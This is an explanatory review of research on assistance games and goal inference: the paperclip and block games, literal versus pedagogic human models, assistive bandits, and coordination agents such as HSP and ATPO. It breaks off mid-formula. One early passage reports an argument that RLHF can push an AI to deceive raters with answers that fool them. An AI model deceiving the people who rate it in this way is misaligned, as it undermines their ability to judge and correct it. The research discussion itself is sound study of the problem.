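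The usual alternative to an assistance game is *reward learning*, which first estimates the reward function and then finds a policy that scores well on the estimate, as RLHF does. In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning about the reward and acting on it, so the assistant can act while it learns and take into account what it will learn later.

This matters on the building site, where the assistant can dig the foundation while it is still learning which building the person wants. A system that separates the stages has to finish learning before it starts digging, or settle on the cottage and ignore any later evidence that the person wants the tower. The assistant can also put off questions that don't affect its next move, such as questions about the roof while it is digging. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues as showing that this kind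 of assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can encourage deception because raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that fool them. Training for high ratings on single replies also discourages clarifying questions. The researchers criticize autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot for a related reason. These tools predict what the user would do next, but a good assistant often does something different, such as building the roof while the user works on another part of the house.

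In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's true goal, not their opinion of the result. During training, a computer can score the assistant against the blueprint it gave the simulated person. Nobody can look up a real user's goal this way, so the benefit in practice depends on how closely the simulated person resembles the user.

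### Good demonstrations and good lessons

Sometimes the robot does have to learn the goal first, because the person won't be there later. In *apprenticeship learning*, a person demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as an assistance game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. The robot gets no new evidence about the goal during deployment, so its best policy is to pursue the average of the goals it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

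Most methods for apprenticeship learning assume that the person does the task as well as possible during the learning phase. If so, inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response. But once the robot learns this way, the person can often do better by giving a less expert but more informative demonstration.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation on a grid. The grid had 3 or 10 landmarks, each with a value between −1 and 1 that only the simulated person knew. The reward on a square depended on these values and on how close the square was to each landmark. In the first half of the game, the robot started in the middle of the grid and watched as the person steered it. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself.

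The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as it could. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to make its path more informative. It chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) records how much the path visited the area around each landmark. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for differing from φ_θ, the pattern of visits that the robot would expect on average from someone with goal θ. The number η sets the balance between the two.

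In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map was much more accurate.

Across 500 randomly drawn goals, the instructive demonstrations led to lower *regret*, the difference between what the robot could have earned had it known the goal and what it earned. The inferred reward was also closer to the true one on two measures. On those measures, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, probably because there was less to teach.

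The robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be competent but imperfect. If it expected random movement, it learned nothing from the path. If it expected perfection, it predicted the same path for many goals, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which goal was right.

The teacher in these tests was an algorithm, and no people took part. The algorithm knew exactly how the robot learned, which would be hard for a human teacher to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the robot, but they warn that software often fails when its assumptions about users are wrong.

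### The paperclip game

Russell introduces assistance games with another of their examples, which is small enough to solve by hand. A person wants paperclips and staples. A clip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person knows θ, but to the robot every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person goes first and chooses to make two clips, one of each, or two staples. The robot sees this choice, then chooses to make 90 clips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

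The robot can't interpret the person's choice without knowing how the person chooses, and the person's best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A natural candidate for the robot's policy is to make more of whatever the person made.

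| Person makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| two clips | 90 clips | 2θ + 90θ = 92θ |
| one of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

The person should make two clips when 92θ is more than 51, which means θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same calculation, the person should make two staples when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. In between, the person should make one of each.

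The robot's policy must also be a best response to the human's. If the robot sees two clips, θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777. Making 90 clips then has an expected value of 90 × 0.777 ≈ 70, compared with 50 for an even split. If it sees one of each, the average is 0.5, so 90 clips would be worth only 45 and the even split is better. The same reasoning applies to staples. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

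A person working alone would behave differently. In Russell's example, clips are worth 45 cents and staples 55 cents. Alone, the person would make two staples, worth $1.10, but with the robot watching, the person makes one of each, worth $1.00. The person gives up 10 cents, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50, so the pair ends up 40 cents ahead.

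Teaching of this kind adds only about 0.3 points here, averaged over all values of θ. If the robot ignores the person and always makes 50 of each, the average total is 51.5. If the person acts as if alone and the robot draws the right conclusions, the average rises to 69.0. In the equilibrium, where the person deliberately informs the robot, it is about 69.3. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the robot's inference.

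The robot ends up acting almost exactly as it would if it knew the person's preferences. Russell says the match is exact, but a robot that knew θ would switch to clips at 5/9, or about 0.556, so it would choose differently only when θ is between about 0.554 and 0.556, or in the matching range for staples.

### Swapping the code

Russell also writes that the game has only one equilibrium, but the code can be reversed. Let two staples mean "make clips" and two clips mean "make staples", while one of each still means "make 50 of each". A person who wants clips now makes two staples, and the total value is

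2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ.

This is more than 51 when θ is above 49/88, or about 0.557. A robot that sees two staples therefore knows that θ is between 0.557 and 1, and its best response is to make 90 clips. The case of two clips is the mirror image. As before, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A person with θ = 0.9 who departs from the code and makes two clips will get 90 staples.

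| Person's code | Robot's code | Value at θ = 0.9 | Average over all θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural | natural | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| swapped | swapped | 81.2 | 68.3 |
| natural | swapped | 10.8 | 24.8 |

In the last row at θ = 0.9, the person makes two clips worth 1.8, and the robot responds with 90 staples worth 9. The robot's only mistake is assuming the wrong code. It has the right prior, knows the reward function apart from θ and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Over all values of θ, this pair earns less than half of the 51.5 that a robot would earn by ignoring the person.

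The natural code does earn 1.6 points more at θ = 0.9, because the person's own two items are the kind that the person wants. Two players who both looked for the best possible pair of policies would therefore both find it. But if the person's items were worthless samples, each code would earn exactly 81 points, and the players would have no reason based on reward to prefer one, like two strangers in front of identical levers.

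The solution to an unknown-goal problem therefore includes a convention, and the assistant's inference about the goal is only as good as its guess about that convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this open and call for research on how two independent players arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

### Working out a code over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addressed a version of that problem in July 2026. Their game lasts T rounds, and the goal can change between rounds. In each round, the person acts, the assistant responds, and both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

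The assistant sees this reward, unlike in the 2016 definition, so it can discover that it has the code wrong. A robot that keeps answering two clips with 90 staples will see low scores and can try something else. In a real application, someone would have to supply a truthful score after every round, and assistance games were supposed to rely less on that kind of feedback.

Their measure of success, *assistance regret*, compares what the two players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same sequence of goals:

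α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned).

With α = 1, the players' average reward must eventually match the best pair's. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so they guarantee the players at least about 63 percent of the best pair's average reward, minus a shortfall that shrinks toward zero over time.

The lower target is used because the full one is too hard to compute. With three actions for each player and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³ ≈ 1.6 million pairs of policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of goals. The proof that no shortcut exists relies on a known hard problem. For example, an assistant might be able to bring one of many toolboxes to a person who needs one particular tool each time but has only k signals. The pair has to choose k toolboxes for the signals to stand for, so that those toolboxes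 together contain as many of the needed tools as possible. This is the *maximum coverage problem*, and guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best answer has been proved NP-hard. No efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than that share in assistance games either, unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The share is achievable because the problem has diminishing returns. Each response the assistant adds to its repertoire helps less if the repertoire is already large. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that assistance games have this property, known as *submodularity*, so they could build on existing algorithms for submodular problems.

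In their general method, the person's algorithm uses the goals so far to plan a policy for each player, then carries out its own half but can't tell the assistant the other half. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the person might take, which finds out by trial and error which response to that action earns the most reward. Some of this learning goes out of date whenever the person's plan changes, so the person's algorithm has to change its plan rarely and the assistant has to adapt quickly when it does.

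This method's regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Without those factors, the regret after 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round. A second method's regret grows as T^(1/2), which would be 100 points, or 0.01 per round. No method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The faster method lets the person announce each change of plan. Before the game starts, the two players agree on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant. They also agree on a randomly drawn string of actions that signals a new policy. When the plan changes, the person plays this string and then spells out the new policy in the code. The assistant switches to it immediately, without having to experiment.

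If each player has three actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the string is 17 actions long and announcing the policy takes another 3, so each announcement takes 20 rounds. The string has to be long enough that the person is unlikely to play it by accident. At this length, the chance of this happening at any point in the game is at most 1 in 10,000.

The guarantees assume that the goals don't depend on how the game has gone. With three goals and only two signals, an adversary who can choose each goal after studying the earlier rounds can keep the players at least T/6 points behind the best fixed pair. The guarantees also require the person to follow the prescribed algorithm, so they apply more directly to two machines than to a machine and a human.

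The slower method needs no agreed code, because the assistant learns from the rewards how to respond to each action. The faster method needs the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination rules out. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether any method can reach the faster rate without such an agreement.

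## Can a goal be inferred without knowing how the person communicates it?

An assistant needs a human model, π_H(a | s, θ), to update its belief about the goal. The probability this model assigns to an action is the *likelihood* in Bayes' rule. The practical questions are which model to use and how much harm a wrong one does.

Most researchers start with a person who is *noisily rational*, or *Boltzmann-rational*, and chooses better actions more often:

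π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

Here Q is the total reward the person expects after taking the action, and β sets how consistently the person picks the best one. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, the person picks the better one half the time when β is 0, 88 percent of the time when β is 1, and almost always when β is 5. The formula doesn't specify whether the person considers how the robot will react when working out Q.

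### Literal and pedagogic people

Suppose a robot watches someone cross a park so that it can learn whether people may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this example to compare two kinds of people. A *literal* person just wants to cross the park and, if the grass is allowed, uses the grass and the pavement equally often. A *pedagogic* person also wants to teach the robot, so they always walk on the grass if it is allowed.

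The person takes the pavement. If the robot starts at 50 percent and assumes a literal person, its probability that the grass is forbidden rises to

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

If the robot assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have used the grass. The robot therefore infers too much if it mistakes a literal person for a teacher, and too little if it mistakes a teacher for a literal person.

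Lazarski and Fisac set out the reasoning in levels:

- H0, the solitary human, pursues the goal as if nobody were watching.
- R1, the literal robot, assumes that the person is H0.
- H2, the pedagogic human, chooses actions with R1's reaction in mind.
- R3, the pragmatic robot, assumes that the person is H2.

Milli and Dragan call this last robot "pedagogic" too. The levels could go on forever, with each player reasoning about the other's reasoning. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, instead look for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's reading of them fit each other. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time at β = 5, compared with 46 percent for a literal pair. At β = 1 the figures were 29 and 24 percent, so teaching helped little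 when the person acted almost at random.

Fisac and colleagues note that there can be more than one fixed point, such as the natural and swapped codes in the paperclip game. One way to choose between such codes is to start the levels from someone who works alone. Lazarski and Fisac compare the result to a focal point, a solution that stands out to both players.

### The inference ceiling

In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, the person adds one block to the stack of two, and then the robot adds one. The L needs one block on top and one at the side, and the non-L shape needs both at the side. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

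The ceiling on the literal robot's belief in the non-L shape, which starts at b, follows from Bayes' rule. A perfectly rational person who wants that shape always places a block at the side, and someone who builds an L alone does so half the time. After a side block, the belief is therefore

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25 and the belief rises to 0.4, the robot expects 0.8 points from another side block and 1.2 from a top block, so it completes an L. A top block from the person would only make the robot certain that the goal is an L.

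Greater rationality would not help, because 0.4 is the limit for a perfectly rational person. The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, because the belief then stays below one half. More generally, if the action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for a single rival goal, the limit is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is always below 1.

### How pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

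A pedagogic person considers what the literal robot will do next. Suppose b is 0.25 and that robot is slightly noisy, with its own β equal to 1. After a side block, it adds another side block with probability 0.40. After a top block, it adds another top block with probability 0.12. These are the points the pair can expect:

| Person's goal | Person places a side block | Person places a top block |
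|---|---|---|
| Non-L shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants an L now has a reason to avoid the side block, because it might make the robot think of the non-L shape. The side block is best only for the non-L shape and the top block is best only for the L, so a pragmatic robot can treat a side block as a signal for the non-L shape. As the person becomes more rational, the robot's belief in the non-L shape after seeing a side block approaches 1 for any starting value of b above zero.

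The person still has to be fairly consistent. If b is 0.25, the pragmatic robot's belief after a side block is about 0.86 when the person's β is 5, but only 0.40 when it is 1. The method also relies on noise in the imagined literal robot's replies. If that robot always gave its best reply, both moves would earn the same for either goal, and the pedagogic person would have no reason to prefer one.

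Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in *action-separable* games, where the pedagogic person's best actions for one goal are never best for another. The person's move signals the goal and is still part of a perfect plan, so the pair gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof covers the limit of perfect rationality, and the tests are calculations on the block game, without human players.

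The class is narrow. Every goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than actions, and one block could never single out one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft. The paperclip game falls outside the class because the person gives up 10 cents to send the signal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) makes the related point that Fisac and colleagues' method, which chooses the most likely action for each goal, does not guarantee a plan that tells all the goals apart.

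### What if the person is not teaching?

Pragmatic reading can backfire with a person who is just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared reward, the four pairings rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person and pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic person and literal robot
3. literal person and literal robot
4. literal person and pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal robot does. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help.

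In the block game, suppose the person wants the non-L shape a quarter of the time and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds an L, so it is right 75 percent of the time with either kind of person. The pragmatic robot is always right with a perfectly rational pedagogic person. With a literal person, it misreads half of those who want an L and is right only 62.5 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot is therefore right more often overall if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

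Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot only with simulated teachers.

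Part of the reason may be that some people in the teaching group behaved literally. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

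A model that predicts people better may not fix this. Milli and Dragan give a numerical example, adapted here to buildings. Of nine players, three want a cottage and six want a tower. One cottage builder and two tower builders start with a corner block, and the other six players make moves that reveal their goal. In an accurate model, a third of each group starts with a corner block. If the robot also assumes that both goals are equally common, it gives the true goal a probability of ½ in all three unclear cases. In a less accurate model, two-thirds of tower builders and a third of cottage builders start with a corner block. The robot then gives the tower a probability of 2/3, and the tower is the true goal in two of the three cases. The less accurate model leads to better inferences here because its error offsets the wrong assumption about how common the goals are.

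Other evidence is more favourable to pragmatic robots. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) tested mismatched pairs in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. With a rational person who wasn't teaching, pragmatic robots succeeded 69 to 74 percent of the time and literal robots 67 to 70 percent, so there was no clear penalty for being pragmatic. The person's behaviour affected success more than the robot's assumptions did. Averaged over the robots, success was 94 percent with a rational person who taught and 70 percent with one who didn't.

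Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. But the researchers had told them which robot expected them to teach it, so the person and the robot already shared part of the convention.

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control because it is more responsive to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. The block game supports this. Someone who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets moves can get either shape, but nobody can get the non-L shape from the literal robot when b is below 1/3. This is a good argument for people who have learned how the robot interprets moves, but it doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's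 finding about people who haven't, and Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether people would learn it.

### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from biases

The work described so far assumes that the person is either literal or pedagogic and, apart from some noise, good at pursuing the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop these assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

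Suppose someone can lay a row or stack blocks on each turn, and always lays a row. All of these descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the move with the highest score | Row 1, stack 0 |
| Chooses the move with the lowest score | Row −1, stack 0 |
| Lays rows whatever the scores are | Row 0, stack 0 |

For any behaviour, an observer can find different pairs of a reward function and a planner (the process that turns rewards into actions) that predict exactly the same moves. One pair assumes that the person maximises a reward function that gives 1 point to whatever they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the predictions unchanged. Any reward function also fits if the planner ignores it.

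Choosing the simplest description is not a reliable way to find the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. With a little extra code, any such program also produces the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But that policy program needs only a few more lines to produce any of the descriptions in the table, so they are all close to the simplest possible. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true description has a very short name.

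A realistic description probably needs a longer program, because it has to include details of human bias. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic program is longer, but they don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, simplicity can't distinguish the true reward function from its opposite, because reversing both signs barely lengthens the program.

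In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. The odds say that her hand is better, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. Her call is consistent with either explanation, even though the rewards are opposite.

An observer can make inference possible again by adding assumptions, usually by assuming a particular planner (the way people turn goals into actions). If people are noisily rational, and the observer knows how they discount future rewards and how the environment works, the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) derive this from earlier results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Perfectly rational behaviour reveals less,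 because it shows which policy is best but not how the others compare.

An observer can also learn the planner from tasks where it already knows the goal, then assume that people plan the same way elsewhere. Some methods instead infer a few specific biases during the interaction. Looking at how Alice makes decisions, such as whether she calculates odds or studies Bob's face, might help, but an observer would first have to work out what the processes in her brain mean. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions of this kind that they did not learn from observation.

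### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Skalse and Abate studied what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. An error in β does not change the ranking of policies. But any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function that is almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about how the person thinks actions change the world.

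The discount factor, γ, matters because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out only at a particular γ. Suppose it gives 980 points for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving one step later. If γ is 0.98, the penalty is worth 980 points at the time of entry, so the pair has no effect on behaviour. If the person's γ is really 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 points, and entering the room brings a net loss of 10. An assistant that assumes 0.98 can't tell whether such a pair belongs in the reward function. Because the amounts can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

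Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct cases in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but the person in those cases has odd habits at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the goal parameters is at most

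(2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, and c is a constant that depends on the policies. Roughly, the condition rules out a person who likes an option less as some reward rises and then likes it more as the reward keeps rising. It can fail even in simple navigation problems.

Hong and colleagues tested this with the game Lunar Lander, in which the unknown goal was the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model of an expert pilot gave poor estimates of where these people wanted to land. The estimates improved steadily as the researchers made the model more like the people.

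The results differ largely because Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and want a guarantee for all of them, while Hong and colleagues estimate a single number and assume the data can identify it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that narrowing the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true one. An assistant can probably tolerate a rough model of the human if it has a short list of plausible goals, but it can't count on doing so if it is open to any goal.

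### Helping someone who is still learning

People also act on goals they haven't worked out yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. The person asks for a machine, and the robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to infer the payouts from the requests.

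If the person already knows the machines and asks for the best one most often, the robot can play the most requested machine and will settle on the right one. If the person is still learning which machine is best, the same policy can fail forever. For example, if the better machine pays nothing on its first try, the person may ask for the other one, the robot will play it, and neither will try the better machine again.

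Chan and colleagues ran experiments with four machines, 50 rounds and several simulated learners. They trained one robot with the correct model of each learner and another that assumed the person already knew the best machine and made only random mistakes. The table shows the change in total payout compared with no help.

| Learner | Correct model | Assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
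| Usually picks the best machine so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines it is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

With the wrong model, three of the four learners would have been better off without the robot.

The learner who repeats a machine after a win and switches after a loss plays badly alone but gained the most from the right assistant. A robot that knows this rule can tell from each request whether the last round paid out, and can then choose the machines itself. With its help, this learner fell 3.5 points short of always playing the best machine, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best learner playing alone. With a robot that took the requests as statements of preference, this learner fell twice as far short as with the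 right assistant.

Using the wrong learning model usually did less harm than ignoring learning, though some wrong models still made things worse. The robot trained for the learner who usually picks the best machine so far was the most versatile and improved the results of all four learners.

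## What has been tried when goal and conventions are both unknown?

An assistant can misread a person's goal if it is wrong about how that person acts, so several research groups have built agents that start out unsure of both the goal and the behavior. The designers give each agent a set of possible partners, and the agent either works out which one it has or learns to work with all of them. These sets range from partners that differ only in how they were trained to people with unknown goals and biases. The agents also differ in whose reward they pursue, which determines whether they help a partner or only adapt to one.

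### Same goal, different training

An Overcooked agent that earns points only for delivered soups can go a long time without earning any, so designers usually speed up its training with small bonuses for useful steps, a technique called *reward shaping*. Two developers who agree that only deliveries count may still choose different bonuses, and their agents can then learn different habits. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, compare this to self-driving cars from different companies, which must all reach the destination but weigh speed against safety differently.

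Their agents train on

points for deliveries + Σₖ wₖ fₖ,

where the six features fₖ include putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and standing near a pot. Each weight wₖ lies between 0 and 10. The agent knows what a delivery is worth but not which weights shaped its partner.

Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights and trained a varied group of agents on each set. From each group they kept one agent, trained as the best response to the others. These ten agents act as a single player by voting on every move. The researchers tested this player with new partners trained on randomly chosen weights. The table shows the average points from deliveries in three kitchens.

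| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard bonuses | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten voting agents, standard bonuses | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting agents, random bonuses | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting agents, evenly spread bonuses | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

In Random3, voting more than tripled the score even though all ten agents had trained with the same bonuses. Spreading the bonuses evenly over the possible range then almost doubled that score. Letting a small neural network choose the weights worked best in the other two kitchens, with 59.3 and 78.5 points. No people took part. Every partner had trained to deliver soup, so the agents faced unfamiliar habits but a known goal.

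### A partner who prefers tomatoes

The FCP agent that spoiled a tomato lover's soups faced an unknown preference in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion and tomato soups are worth 20 points each there, and tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that a team scores more by making onion soup. FCP's practice partners had all learned to cook only onion soup, so the agent had never trained with a partner who wanted tomatoes.

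In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues add practice partners with other preferences. Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), uses two reward functions. The game reward R_t gives points for soup. The hidden reward R_w belongs to the partner, and only the partner sees it:

R_w(s, a¹, a²) = w · φ(s, a¹, a²).

Here φ records which events happen, such as picking up a tomato, and w gives the partner's reward for each kind of event. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 to the partner, and picking up an onion is worth −5, 0 or 5. Some partners earn 10 for adding an ingredient that ruins a soup. HSP draws 36 of the 34,992 possible reward combinations at random, trains a partner for each and keeps 18 that behave very differently from one another. It adds 18 partners trained on the ordinary game reward, then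 trains the final agent with the combined 36 partners.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing, meaning one that doesn't adapt to the AI, is the partner's best choice under some hidden reward. This holds whether the behaviour comes from strong preferences, private conventions or mistakes. Hidden rewards are therefore a good way to generate varied partners, but a hidden reward that explains someone's behaviour may have little to do with what they want. *CooT* (2025), which uses their set-up for another coordination method, describes hidden rewards as producing "behavioral preferences or conventions".

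HSP adapts to its partner, but its final agent maximises the game reward, not the partner's hidden reward, so it assists only when the partner's wishes also earn points. It has a reason to help with tomato soup because tomato soup earns 20 points, mixed soup earns nothing and the partner won't switch to onions. One scripted test partner only puts onions on the counters. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, HSP scored 107.5 with this partner and the best rival scored 88.9, but the points were for soup. An assistant that took the partner's behaviour as its goal would have fetched more onions.

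To train the agent to help in Distant Tomato, the designers supplemented the game reward with bonuses for picking up a tomato when a tomato soup needed one and for placing tomatoes well, and with a 15-point penalty for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These adjustments still had half their original strength at the end of training. The rival agents trained with bonuses too.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 277.9 points, while the three rival methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The results with people were much closer. Sixty volunteers, twelve in each of five kitchens, first played freely with four AI partners and ranked them. Each then played 24 games, trying to score as many points as possible. Volunteers ranked HSP highest in every kitchen except one, where they preferred the rival method MEP. But in the Distant Tomato kitchen, HSP averaged about 319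 points and the rival method FCP about 336, and scores varied widely between games.

People trying to score points can switch to onions, which hides the difference between the agents. HSP still made fewer wrong placements in pots that already held tomatoes, 0.21 per game compared with at least 0.37 for the others. It was also the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to those pots. Its largest lead in points came in a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 382.5 compared with 323.5 for the next-best agent. The other agents mostly ignored the middle pot.

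Yu and colleagues treat people's feedback as the main measure, because game points may not reflect how well an agent serves someone who cares about other things. The volunteers' rankings are the study's closest measure of how well the agents did on the volunteers' own rewards.

Powell and colleagues later ran HSP with their own test partners. It scored 26.8, 14.8 and 24.9 points in the three kitchens, about the same as one agent trained with standard bonuses. The voting agents had an advantage because HSP is a single agent. Still, practising with many hidden rewards did little to prepare HSP for partners who shared its goal but had trained differently.

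### A list of tasks and teammates

An HSP agent has access to the game's own reward, but *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) hides the task as well. Its agent, ATPO, starts with a library of models. Each model describes a task, its reward and how the teammate would behave, and includes a precomputed policy. ATPO then joins a teammate without seeing any rewards, the teammate's moves or the full state of the game.

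After each step, ATPO uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every model from its latest observation. It then follows each model's policy in proportion to that model's probability, so a model with a probability of 0.7 has its policy followed 70 percent of the time. Each policy assumes that its own model is correct, so ATPO never chooses a move to find out which model is right.

In one test of ATPO, two hunters on a grid have to reach two sleeping animals. The ATPO agent doesn't know where the animals are, sees only the neighbouring squares and misses things there 30 percent of the time. Its teammate heads for the nearest animal, so seeing the teammate also gives a clue to where the animals are. ATPO usually identified the right layout quickly, but took somewhat longer to finish than an agent that knew the layout from the start.

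Each of the 2022 tests hid only the task or only the teammate's behaviour. *Making Friends in the Dark*, a follow-up by the same team, covers eleven domains. One of them, a hunt, varies both, using eight models that combine different tasks and teammates. ATPO averaged 82.7 points there, compared with 84.4 for an agent that knew the right model and 35.3 for one that followed a randomly chosen policy from the library at each step. Across all the domains, the right model had a probability of around 70 percent after 10 steps and 90 percent after 20.

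In three other domains, including Overcooked, following random policies from the library did slightly better than ATPO. Either the models were so similar or the results so noisy that identifying the right model brought no visible benefit.

Larger libraries made the task harder, but not drastically. With up to 32 models of a grid game, ATPO always scored above 70 on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent that knows and sees everything is 100. The number of states in each model was a bigger problem. Computing the policy for a single model with 4,831 states took almost 12 hours on average. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a method for much larger domains that also works without seeing the full state or the teammates' actions.

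The teammates in both ATPO studies were programs, and the true model was always in the library, so the experiments didn't test what happens when it is missing. Under Bayes' rule the result is discouraging, as it was for Russell's robot when its price range left out the true value. Suppose the library contains only the cottage and the tower, but the person is building a bridge. The assistant starts at even odds and sees three long rows, each four times as likely from a cottage builder as from a tower builder. It is now more than 98 percent sure of the cottage. More long rows make it even surer, and no observation can lead it to the bridge.

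### A range of possible rewards

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, replace the list of tasks with a continuous range. Their method, STUN, assumes that the partner's reward is a mixture of known parts, such as

R = B₁R₁ + B₂R₂ + … + BₖRₖ,

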